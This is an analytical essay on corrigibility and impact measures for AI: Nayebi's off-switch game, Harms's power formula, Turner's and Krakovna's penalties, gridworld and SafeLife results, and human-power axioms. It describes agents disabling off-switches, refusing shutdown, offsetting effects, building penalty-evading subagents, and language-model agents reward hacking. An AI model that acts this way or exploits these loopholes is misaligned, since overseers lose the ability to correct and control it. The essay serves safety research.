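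In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adopts the five desiderata of 2015 as the definition of corrigibility. He first proves that, for a certain class of environments, no single reward function can make an agent that maximises total discounted reward meet all five desiderata throughout the class. In these environments, the agent earns nothing after shutting down, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, because they let the agent earn far more by rewiring its reward than by shutting down.

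Nayebi's positive results concern a version of the "off-switch game", in which an assistant and a human each observe only part of the situation. The assistant can act at once and disable the switch, propose an action and wait for approval, or turn itself off. It may also send the human messages. Its objective combines five utilities, in this order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off.
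2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty between 0 and 1 based on attainable utility preservation, an impact measure discussed in the next section.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, which lies between −*B* and *B*.

The order is lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked utility matters only when the higher-ranked ones are equal. Nayebi achieves this with a weighted sum of the utilities, in which the weights are far enough apart to prevent trade-offs.

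For example, let *B* be 1 and let the weights be 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first term by 40, from 20 to −20. The other four terms can rise by at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26, so the assistant waits. A lie lowers the total by 12, while impact and usefulness together can add at most 7. An impact penalty of 0.5 lowers the total by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that usefulness can add. But an impact penalty of 0.3 lowers it by only 1.5, so the assistant might accept it for a better result. The designer therefore has to decide how small an impact is worth preventing before choosing the weights.

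Nayebi's first theorem is that if the gaps are large enough, every optimal assistant in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. Among the policies that do all this, it chooses the most useful. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful on average. But the expected benefit can't be negative if the human always turns the assistant off when that is the better option and turning it off does no harm on average.

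Nayebi argues that the strict ranking avoids the earlier impossibility result. But the weighted sum is still a single number that the agent maximises. The more important difference is that the one-round game has no action that changes the reward.

### How far Nayebi's guarantees extend

A trained system would only approximate these utilities. Nayebi's second theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an unwanted impact. With the weights above and a smallest relevant impact of 0.5, the limit is about 2.25 × (*p* + 4*m*), where *p* is how far the assistant's planning falls short of optimal and *m* is the largest error in its learned utility. If both are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 11%. However, *m* is the largest error over every possible history, and training normally reduces only the average error on the cases it covers.

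The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, but only for an agent that heavily discounts future rewards. The proof requires the safety margin for each utility to be larger than 2*M*γ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *M* is the sum of the first four weights plus *B* times the fifth. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of *M* because the first three weights are each larger. So γ must be below 1/9, and a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1/81 of the same reward now.

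The theorem's other guarantees are weaker still. One concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control of the agent. Over 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the meter rising above 0.9 is at most about 99.6%. Another guarantees a benefit to people only if the expected usefulness of every round is *B*, the maximum possible, and there is no error in learning or planning.

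Nayebi also proves a limit on checking agents that an attacker may have altered. No program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and which no program can solve. We could take any program, build an agent that violates corrigibility exactly when the program stops, and run the checker on that agent. Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

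The 2025 version calls the framework the first "implementable" one and suggests stand-ins for each utility in language models, such as factual accuracy tests for truthfulness. In the 2026 version, Nayebi claims a complete formal solution for the off-switch game but says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Neither version reports an experiment. The 2026 claim fits the proofs better, provided it refers to the one-round game.

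### A formula based on the principal's power

Max Harms thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property, and that assembling it from separate requirements is a mistake. He proposes building agents whose only goal is to be corrigible to a particular person or group, called the principal. In 2024 he tried to write this goal as a formula, which he labelled "faux" because he expected it to be wrong.

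The formula starts with a measure of power. Suppose the principal has values *v*′, and use some other values *v* as a yardstick. Harms draws both at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple values, and defines power as the difference between two averages:

power = (average score by *v* if the principal acts on *v*) − (average score by *v* if the principal acts on *v*′)

The principal's actual values are *v*′ in both averages, so only the effect of the action should make a difference.

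In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average, compared with 13.3 if someone with random values ordered for her. Her power is the difference, about 31. Servants who always follow orders raise it to about 57. If the servants instead ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, her power is zero even though she gets what she wants, because what she does makes no difference to what they bring.

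Harms then defines an AI's corrigibility as the power it adds, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score measures how closely the principal's likely values match what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and is meant to discourage brainwashing.

If the principal gives only one instruction, an AI that maximises this formula seemed likely to shut down when told to, because obeying gives the principal's action an effect. But when Harms considered longer periods, he found that the AI might refuse to shut down because the principal could want its help later. The similarity score also discourages harmless influence, such as teaching someone the history of philosophy, and prevents the AI from protecting the principal from manipulation by other people.

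In 2025 Harms found a much worse flaw while working through a toy problem. An AI can increase the difference between the two averages by making the second one very low. Suppose the principal is equally likely to love pizza or cake, and values the favourite at 1, the other dish at 0 and a famine at −10. The principal's orders reveal the values the principal is acting on, and the AI can also see the principal's true values.

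| What the AI does | First average | Second average | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the order | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causes a famine if the order matches the principal's true values, and otherwise obeys | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

In the second average, the order always matches the principal's true values, so the second AI always causes a famine. In the first average, the order matches those values only half the time, so the result is less bad. The formula therefore favours the AI that causes famines. Real people's orders usually match their values, so this AI would ruin their lives almost every time. The similarity score doesn't prevent this, because the AI never changes anyone's values.

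Harms considered dropping the second average, but an AI might then respond to an unclear order by gathering power, since that would help with most values the principal might have. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. It had been public for about a year, and none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the flaw, but it was exact enough for a small calculation to refute it. Harms still favours corrigibility as an AI's only goal, but he said in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

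### When does a proved property deserve the name?

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Koen Holtman, 2019) constructs agents that provably satisfy the five desiderata of 2015 and a sixth of Holtman's own. Holtman used "corrigible" as shorthand for having these properties, and he had to defend that usage against a critic who had read the abstract and the first few pages. The critic objected that an agent could satisfy a formal property without being corrigible, because the property might match corrigible behaviour only in certain situations. The critic also asked how an agent that receives only an on-or-off signal could tell whether a person had pressed the button or a rock had fallen on it.

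Holtman called this description of his paper broadly correct, and said that mathematical papers routinely use a word in both an informal and a formal sense. Every proof has boundary conditions, and his abstract limited the result to "non-hostile universes". He had also deliberately designed his agent to stop after any press, because he didn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in an emergency. He accepted that a rock might sometimes stop the agent by accident.

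Holtman's reply justifies the proofs, but his own paper gives a good reason for the critic's caution. It describes an agent that satisfies every desideratum but is still less corrigible than people would like. Meeting the desiderata is therefore not enough to make an agent corrigible in the ordinary sense.

Hudson's and Nayebi's constructions don't fully meet even the 2015 list.

| Desideratum from 2015 | Hudson's transformed goals | Nayebi's ranked utilities |
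|---|---|---|
| Shut down when told | Yes, for requests through designated channels | Yes, in the one-round game |
| Don't prevent the instruction | Yes, if prevention has a cost and refusal has none | Yes, in the one-round game |
| Don't cause the instruction | The bonus gives no reason to | The agent won't lie to bring it about, but might use true statements |
| Create only obedient agents | Needs a list of actions to avoid | Assumes that new agents inherit the same utilities |
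| Otherwise pursue the original goal | Yes, until the first request | Only with approval, and after four other aims |

Both constructions rely largely on assumptions to handle the creation of other agents. Hudson also narrows the meaning of "corrigible" to updates through designated channels. In the grid experiment, an agent behaved as intended only if it disabled the other shutdown tile. Nayebi keeps the list of desiderata but reads the fifth loosely, since an assistant that asks permission for everything is far from an ordinary maximiser. Harms aimed for the broader idea behind the list, but an AI that maximised his formula might make itself incorrigible as one way of ruining things.

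Some of the old requirements may be mistaken. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. Hudson's construction gives an agent no new reason to encourage this.

Holtman had assumed readers would take "corrigible" to mean the 2015 list. By late 2019 he had found that some researchers meant an agent that lets people override its goal with a button, while others meant one that keeps learning what people want. He has since tried to avoid the word in his technical papers.

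## What did requirements and formulas each teach about limiting an AI's impact?

"Impact" is as hard to define as "corrigible". An impact measure assigns a number to how much an agent's action changes the world. Designers subtract a multiple of that number from the agent's reward, hoping the penalty will protect whatever they forgot to mention. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

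In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein described two challenges: defining low impact, and making sure the impact isn't so low that the AI does nothing useful. The best-known list of requirements for impact measures left out the second challenge.

### Turner's sixteen requirements

In 2018 Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, published sixteen desiderata for an impact measure that would be safe even in an arbitrarily powerful agent. They fall into five groups.

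- Generality: the measure should work with any goal, without information about human values, for any way of representing the world and in any computable environment.
- Size: the penalty should grow with the scale of the impact and with its irreversibility, and designers should know how much impact the measure allows before they switch the agent on.
- Control: the measure should never make the agent less corrigible, and it should penalise plans that would do great damage if somebody stopped the agent halfway. (Juggling bombs is such a plan, however good the juggler.)
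- Loopholes: the agent should have no incentive to undo its own results so as to look harmless ("offsetting"), to stop other people from changing things ("clinginess"), to get others to do its damage for it ("scapegoating") or to evade the measure by building successors. The measure should also catch harmful actions that nobody has thought of.
- Design: the measure should express a crisp and universal idea ("natural kind"), need no arbitrary patches and be feasible to compute, at least approximately.

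Rohin Shah liked the list but didn't know how to make its items exact enough to check. Turner answered that five of them could be proved for a given measure: corrigibility, no offsetting, avoidance of clinginess and scapegoating, no incentive to evade the measure, and, in a limited sense, robustness. He thought nine others would be obvious from a measure's design, and he accepted that "natural kind" and feasibility were subjective.

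Some of the nine requirements are not so "obvious" to check. It is easy to see whether a formula mentions human values. But to judge whether a penalty grows with the scale of an impact, we already need an idea of scale, which the measure was meant to supply.

Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind had proposed a shorter list:

1. Penalise an effect if and only if the agent could achieve its objective without it.
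2. Penalise the agent for its own effects and not for other changes in its environment.
3. Penalise irreversible effects more than reversible ones.
4. Let the penalty accumulate as irreversible effects do.

Turner's list covers the last three. He dropped the first because he thought most of the difficulty lay in defining "necessary". If the objective is to maximise a reward, a great deal of destruction may be necessary for the last small gain. But the first item was the only one on either list that plainly protected the agent's ability to do its job.

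### A useless measure that meets nearly every item

Shah used a trivial example to show what the requirements were missing. If an agent's utility can't exceed 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, a penalty of 1.01 on every action except inaction means the agent can get at most 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 by acting, so it never acts. It therefore never offsets anything, clings to anything or builds a dangerous successor. According to Shah, this penalty meets every requirement except "natural kind".

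The claim holds only if some items are read generously. A constant penalty doesn't grow with the size or irreversibility of an impact. Shah counted the items requiring this as met because the agent never takes a larger or less reversible action, which he took to be their point.

Turner pointed out that "natural kind" was on the list and said he was thinking of adding a requirement to exclude such cases. Shah replied that naturalness is a matter of taste, and that he found "anything other than inaction is impactful" more natural than the formula Turner had proposed. But whether a measure that forbids everything is a bad one isn't a matter of taste.

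### Shah's conjecture

Shah wanted to add the requirement that the measure by itself rule out human extinction while still letting AI systems do most of what people already used them for. This led him to conjecture that no impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophic plan) and useful all at once.

Any two of the three requirements seem compatible, as with Kleinberg's axioms for clustering. The constant penalty is objective and safe, and a penalty of zero is objective and useful. A penalty derived from complete knowledge of what people value could be safe and useful.

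Shah argued for the conjecture with an example from the game of Go. If people had cared enormously about never losing to a machine, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't depend on values would treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours, so it would either permit the catastrophe there or forbid something harmless and useful here.

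Turner replied that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve their goals, whereas people who lose at Go can still switch the program off and win later. Another participant offered the goal of never causing extreme suffering, which a single failure would make permanently impossible to achieve. Turner doubted that people's basic preferences take this form. If they did, learning of a single past instance would mean learning that the universe was partly ruined forever.

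Shah said he had not proved the conjecture, or even argued for it strongly enough that everyone should believe it. Turner warned that "universal quantifiers are strong" and that people easily mistake a problem they don't yet know how to solve for an impossible one. He said earlier problems with impact measures had also looked insoluble, partly because researchers believed claims like this one. Shah then restated the conjecture as a demand that anyone making a new proposal explain why his argument doesn't apply to it.

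Shah also said he would change his mind about a particular measure if its defender showed that it captures the underlying concept, using an argument that covers "all possible cases" and assumes as little as possible about them. The defender could also show, just as generally, that the concept doesn't matter because the measure achieves what people wanted from the concept. Hearing that nobody could think of a counterexample would not persuade Shah, since he had usually looked for one himself and failed. Turner didn't claim to meet this standard. He said that his measure was not yet safe for advanced AI, and argued only that nobody should call its faults impossible to fix.

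Each man was asking the other for a universal proof, and neither had one. Shah's standard is reasonable for a measure meant to restrain a very capable agent, which might find the one case the measure's designers missed. But no early proposal could meet that standard, so it would be a poor way to decide what to study next.

Turner later said the list should no longer guide research, though he thought Shah's three requirements were about right. Then, in July 2020, he added a note withdrawing the list as a way of grading measures. He suspected people who argued over desiderata had different aims in mind. He preferred to start from the ways a project can fail. An agent can make what people want impossible or much harder to get, or stop them from correcting it.

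### Two formulas for impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided an impact penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is the situation with which we compare the present one, and the deviation measure says how far apart the two are. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × (deviation from the baseline),

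where a larger β makes it more cautious. This leaves room for intended effects. An agent that makes omelettes can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

The paper compares three baselines:

- the starting state, in which the agent began;
- inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything;
- stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

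Relative reachability is a deviation measure that counts lost options. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. For a current state s and a baseline state s′, the deviation is the average over all states y of

max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Only losses count, because the maximum replaces any negative difference with zero.

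Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. For a reward function Rᵢ, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for Rᵢ. The penalty adds up the changes in these values, compared with doing nothing (∅):

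penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent divides this by a scale, such as the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its task reward. Because the penalty uses absolute values, gains count as well as losses. The auxiliary goals needn't include what people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, on the theory that an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many.

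### The vase, calculated

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a room. It can walk straight through a vase, or walk round it and take a penalty of 0.1. For simplicity, either route takes one step.

There are four states, since the robot can be on either side and the vase can be intact or broken. If the robot waits or walks round the vase, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two with a broken vase. Relative reachability gives breaking the vase a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 and walking round it a penalty of 0. With β = 1, breaking the vase is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and walking round it is worth 0.9.

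The AUP example uses four auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with its condition true. With a discount factor of 0.9, a condition that holds from now on has a value of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and one that holds from the next step on has a value of 9. The Q-values are as follows.

| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Walk round | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
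| Vase broken | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Robot on the near side | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Robot on the far side | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Walking round the vase changes two of the values by 1 each, so its penalty is 2. Breaking the vase changes one value by 10 and three by 1 each, so its penalty is 13. The scale is 10 + 9 + 10 + 9 = 38. With λ = 1, breaking the vase scores 1 − 13/38, or about 0.66, and walking round it scores 0.9 − 2/38, or about 0.85.

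Both penalties make the robot go around the vase if their weights are large enough. The robot breaks the vase if β is below 0.2 or λ is below about 0.35. Neither formula accounts for whether people like the vase, so the robot would go just as far out of its way to avoid breaking one that its owner was about to throw away.

### Failures in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

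In one level, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, because they took the dish away. Once the person eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized for that loss. Turner called this fault clinginess, and Krakovna called it interference. The inaction baseline removes it, since the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

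The inaction baseline has a fault of its own. In another level, the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Agents without a penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the score fell to 0. The agent saved the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke as it would have if the agent had never acted. This behavior is called offsetting, and the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had introduced, prevents it by penalizing each action only once, when the agent takes it.

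In the last of these levels, a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable. This penalty fails here with every baseline, because the agent can't return to the starting state after either push and so receives the maximum penalty on both routes. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

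These scores slightly overstate how well the penalties would work on a new task. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each level and kept the one with the best true performance, which a designer with a new task wouldn't know. Krakovna said on AXRP that she ran such simple cases because she felt the idea of impact wasn't "really grounded" without a specific example. She also found interference difficult to describe at first, and for a while had only the example.

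Turner and colleagues tested an agent on five levels, changing one design choice at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing a side effect, but it did not see this penalty. Most versions of the agent used 30 random auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level.

| Version | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet |
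|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids | fails |
| AUP with inaction baseline | avoids | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids |
| AUP counting only losses | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids | avoids |
| AUP without planning ahead | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids | avoids |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | avoids | avoids | fails | fails | avoids |
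| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | avoids | avoids |

The off-switch level shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch keeps abilities that it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with the inaction baseline, but warned that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

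The version without planning fails because its penalty compares acting now with waiting only one step. Suppose that the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. It should be about 250, because an agent that kept doing nothing would be shut down. Turner and colleagues repaired this with "rollouts", which compare what happens if the agent does nothing for several further steps in both cases.

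Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too, once it had the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the table is not evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability. They found that as few as five random goals were enough in the box level, which supports their theory that when one goal becomes harder to achieve, others tend to as well.

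The experiments are also relevant to Shah's worry about usefulness. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which brought every auxiliary Q-value to zero and made the penalty equal to the scale. The agent therefore received 1 − λ for finishing its task. With λ = 1.01, this reward is −0.01, the same as under Shah's constant penalty, and the agent never finishes.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds have only dozens of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so small disturbances can spread. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they said that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

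In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measured how much the agents disturbed those. Learning Q-values for many random goals would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress each of 100,000 images from random exploration into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

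The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty, after five or six million steps.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% as many |

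A cruder penalty counted every cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted, agents with this penalty caused fewer side effects than agents with AUP, but they also earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward and wandered about.

This is good evidence that the penalty reduced side effects, though the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. It is less clear why the penalty worked. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result. The penalty also sometimes raised the task reward, and Turner and colleagues suspected it was helping the agents learn for reasons unrelated to safety. Raising λ to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

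### Faults that remained after the repairs

The stepwise baseline removed the agent's incentive to offset its effects, but some offsetting is good. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless someone shuts the door. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it gives the agent no reason to do so.

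*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by Krakovna and colleagues, instead rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, compared with a baseline. It allows all offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that the agent can close doors without also putting vases back on belts. The paper also defines interference, which had previously been described only through an example.

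*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raised three objections to that remedy. A reward large enough to protect the finished task might lead the agent to ignore harm that comes afterwards. Many tasks have no finishing point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a new reason to avoid shutdown. The paper proposed letting an agent undo the steps it took to complete the task, such as opening a door, but not the result of the task, a distinction that no existing baseline makes.

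Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent with the stepwise baseline could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define a suitable baseline for every task.

Lindner and colleagues added a problem with chaotic environments. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions precisely will find that even walking around changes next month's weather. A strong penalty then prevents it from moving, and a weak one may let it cause a hurricane. An ordinary change in the weather can be as hard to reverse as a hurricane, but people care only about the hurricane, so they concluded that the deviation measure needs information about values.

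Armstrong had a smaller example, which Krakovna retold on the podcast. A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and people mind only if the water was some special kind. Krakovna suggested that designers could put such preferences into the weights an impact measure gives to different states. This gives up the first of Shah's three properties to keep the other two. Krakovna thought it might still be better than having an AI learn human values in general, because people could inspect a separate impact penalty more easily.

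A more troubling loophole is that AUP measures what the agent itself can attain. Suppose the agent builds a second machine to pursue its task. If the machine obeys the agent, the agent can now achieve far more, so the penalty is large. But if the machine ignores the agent's orders and makes up for every resource it takes from the agent, the agent's own Q-values stay the same and the penalty is almost zero, whatever the machine does to everybody else.

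A participant in the discussion of Turner's list described a machine of this kind in 2018, and Armstrong later wrote a series of essays on subagents and impact measures. Turner doubted that a machine could take so much and leave the agent's abilities unchanged. He also suggested a filter that would reject any action that didn't directly serve the agent's task, but said he didn't know whether it would work for actions of every size. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review that cites Armstrong's essays, concludes that even defining low impact still poses many problems.

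Another objection to all of these formulas is that AI might do its worst damage gradually, as people come to depend on many systems and lose track of a fast-changing world. Each system's impact could still be modest by any of these measures. Turner thought that limiting each agent would at least slow this process, provided the combined impact of many agents stayed close to the sum of their separate limits.

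### Side effects in language-model agents

Researchers still use the old test levels, though now often with language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the box level as text, without telling them the aim or the rules. The models' average reward was 6.4 to 9.5 points higher than their true score, which also counts the damage. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the safe route has a true score of 43, while the short route, which leaves the box stuck in the corner, earns a reward of 45 and a true score of 35. That gap of 10 points is close to the models' averages, so they probably left the box stuck in most of their runs.

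In the second study, agents also learned to avoid damage without an impact measure. The agents, built on Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, received a one-bit warning whenever they did something dangerous, and wrote rules for themselves between rounds. Both found the safe route within three rounds of three attempts. Krakovna and colleagues had expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable than learning from human oversight. The study doesn't settle that question because it compared its method with other prompts, not with a penalty. The warning signal also had a definition of damage built in.

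*HarvestBench* (2026) measures what language-model agents will give up to avoid a harm they can see. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. This finding is about the models' values, and neither relative reachability nor AUP was designed to distinguish between wild and farm animals.

Applying the formulas themselves to such agents is harder. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that the formulas require observable states and so suit only simple environments. The version of AUP that Nayebi uses for low impact works with the agent's beliefs about the state, so in theory it doesn't need the state to be observable.

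Calculating the penalty still requires a model of the world. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to write such models from descriptions of simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference model. Some mismatches may be harmless, since one situation can have several reasonable models, but an impact penalty can't protect a person whom the model leaves out.

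### What changed later research

The list most clearly influenced the work of its own author, Turner, who designed AUP to satisfy all sixteen items. Yet one of its most useful items came from a formula. Krakovna and colleagues discovered offsetting by working out what an agent with the inaction baseline would do with a vase. Turner then made avoiding offsetting a requirement and found a baseline that met it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of that baseline. The more abstract items, such as "natural kind", didn't lead to a comparable fix.

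Nobody has proved or refuted Shah's conjecture, but it still influenced the discussion. Krakovna came to agree with it, and the later proposals to add human preferences to impact measures are what we would expect if it were true. The constant penalty influenced the discussion faster, because one line of arithmetic showed that the list needed a requirement about usefulness.

Turner proved a result about an early version of AUP that covered every computable goal. If an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other. So the agent can't make progress without incurring a penalty. Shah thought this showed only that the formula is biased towards inaction, not that it measures impact. The theorem indeed doesn't establish how large the penalty will be, or whether it will be larger for worse actions.

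Later researchers drew mostly on the formulas. Lindner and colleagues organised their critique around the formulas' division into baseline, deviation measure and weight. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in its own penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of AUP's penalty but replaced the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. Turner used the idea of attainable utility in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and in a formal definition of power.

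## Can a set of axioms single out one measure?

The sixteen requirements for impact measures did not determine a formula, and relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were formulas with no proof that they were the right ones. A characterisation theorem can fill both gaps by deriving a formula from axioms. Anyone who objects to a result can then trace it to an assumption.

### Shapley's value

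In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how people who work together should divide what they earn. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol run a business, and we know what each group of them could earn.

| Who works | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Ann alone | 6 |
| Bob alone, Carol alone, or Bob and Carol | 0 |
| Ann and Bob | 12 |
| Ann and Carol | 18 |
| All three | 30 |

Textbooks usually state Shapley's result with four axioms:

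- Efficiency: the shares add up to what everyone earns together.
- Symmetry: two people get the same share if they would add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people run two businesses, each person's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two.

We can see that these axioms determine the shares by splitting the business's earnings into four parts. Ann earns 6 by herself. Ann and Bob together earn an extra 12 − 6 = 6, and Ann and Carol together earn an extra 18 − 6 = 12. The remaining 30 − 6 − 6 − 12 = 6 comes only when all three work. Within each part, the people required are interchangeable and nobody else adds anything, so those people split it equally. Ann gets 6 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 17, Bob gets 3 + 2 = 5 and Carol gets 6 + 2 = 8. Every game of this kind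 splits into such parts (some may be negative), so only one rule satisfies all four axioms.

The rule also has a direct formula, which averages what each person adds on joining over all six orders in which the three people can join. In the order Bob, Ann, Carol, for example, Bob adds 0, Ann adds 12 and Carol adds 18. The averages are again 17 for Ann, 5 for Bob and 8 for Carol.

Someone who thinks that 17 is too much for Ann has to reject an axiom. Splitting the total equally among everyone would violate only the null player axiom. Splitting it equally among those who ever add something would violate only additivity, which is probably the easiest of the four to give up because it has the least to do with fairness.

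### One person's power

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, tried to derive a measure of human power in a similar way. They want an AI system, which they call a robot, to use it as an objective. The robot would keep people able to attain a wide range of things they might want, rather than try to learn what they do want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they chose formulas to suit a list of desiderata. Their revised account, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), turns most of the list into axioms and proves which formulas follow.

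An older measure, "empowerment", is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham object that it is not clearly connected to attaining goals and does not account for people's mistakes.

Their robot has a model of the world's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which Ann is at home. The robot doesn't know which goal Ann has, but it can predict how she would act given any particular goal.

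The first level of the measure is a person's capability to attain a single goal, and it has these axioms:

- Capability depends only on the probabilities of what would happen if the person pursued the goal, given how the robot and other people behave.
- It is 0 exactly when the person can't reach the goal.
- It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and less than 1 otherwise, because a goal can stop mattering before anyone attains it.
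- Before then, it depends only on the probabilities of having various capabilities at the next step, and rises continuously with them.
- If two situations share a possible next step with the same probability, that step doesn't affect which situation is better.

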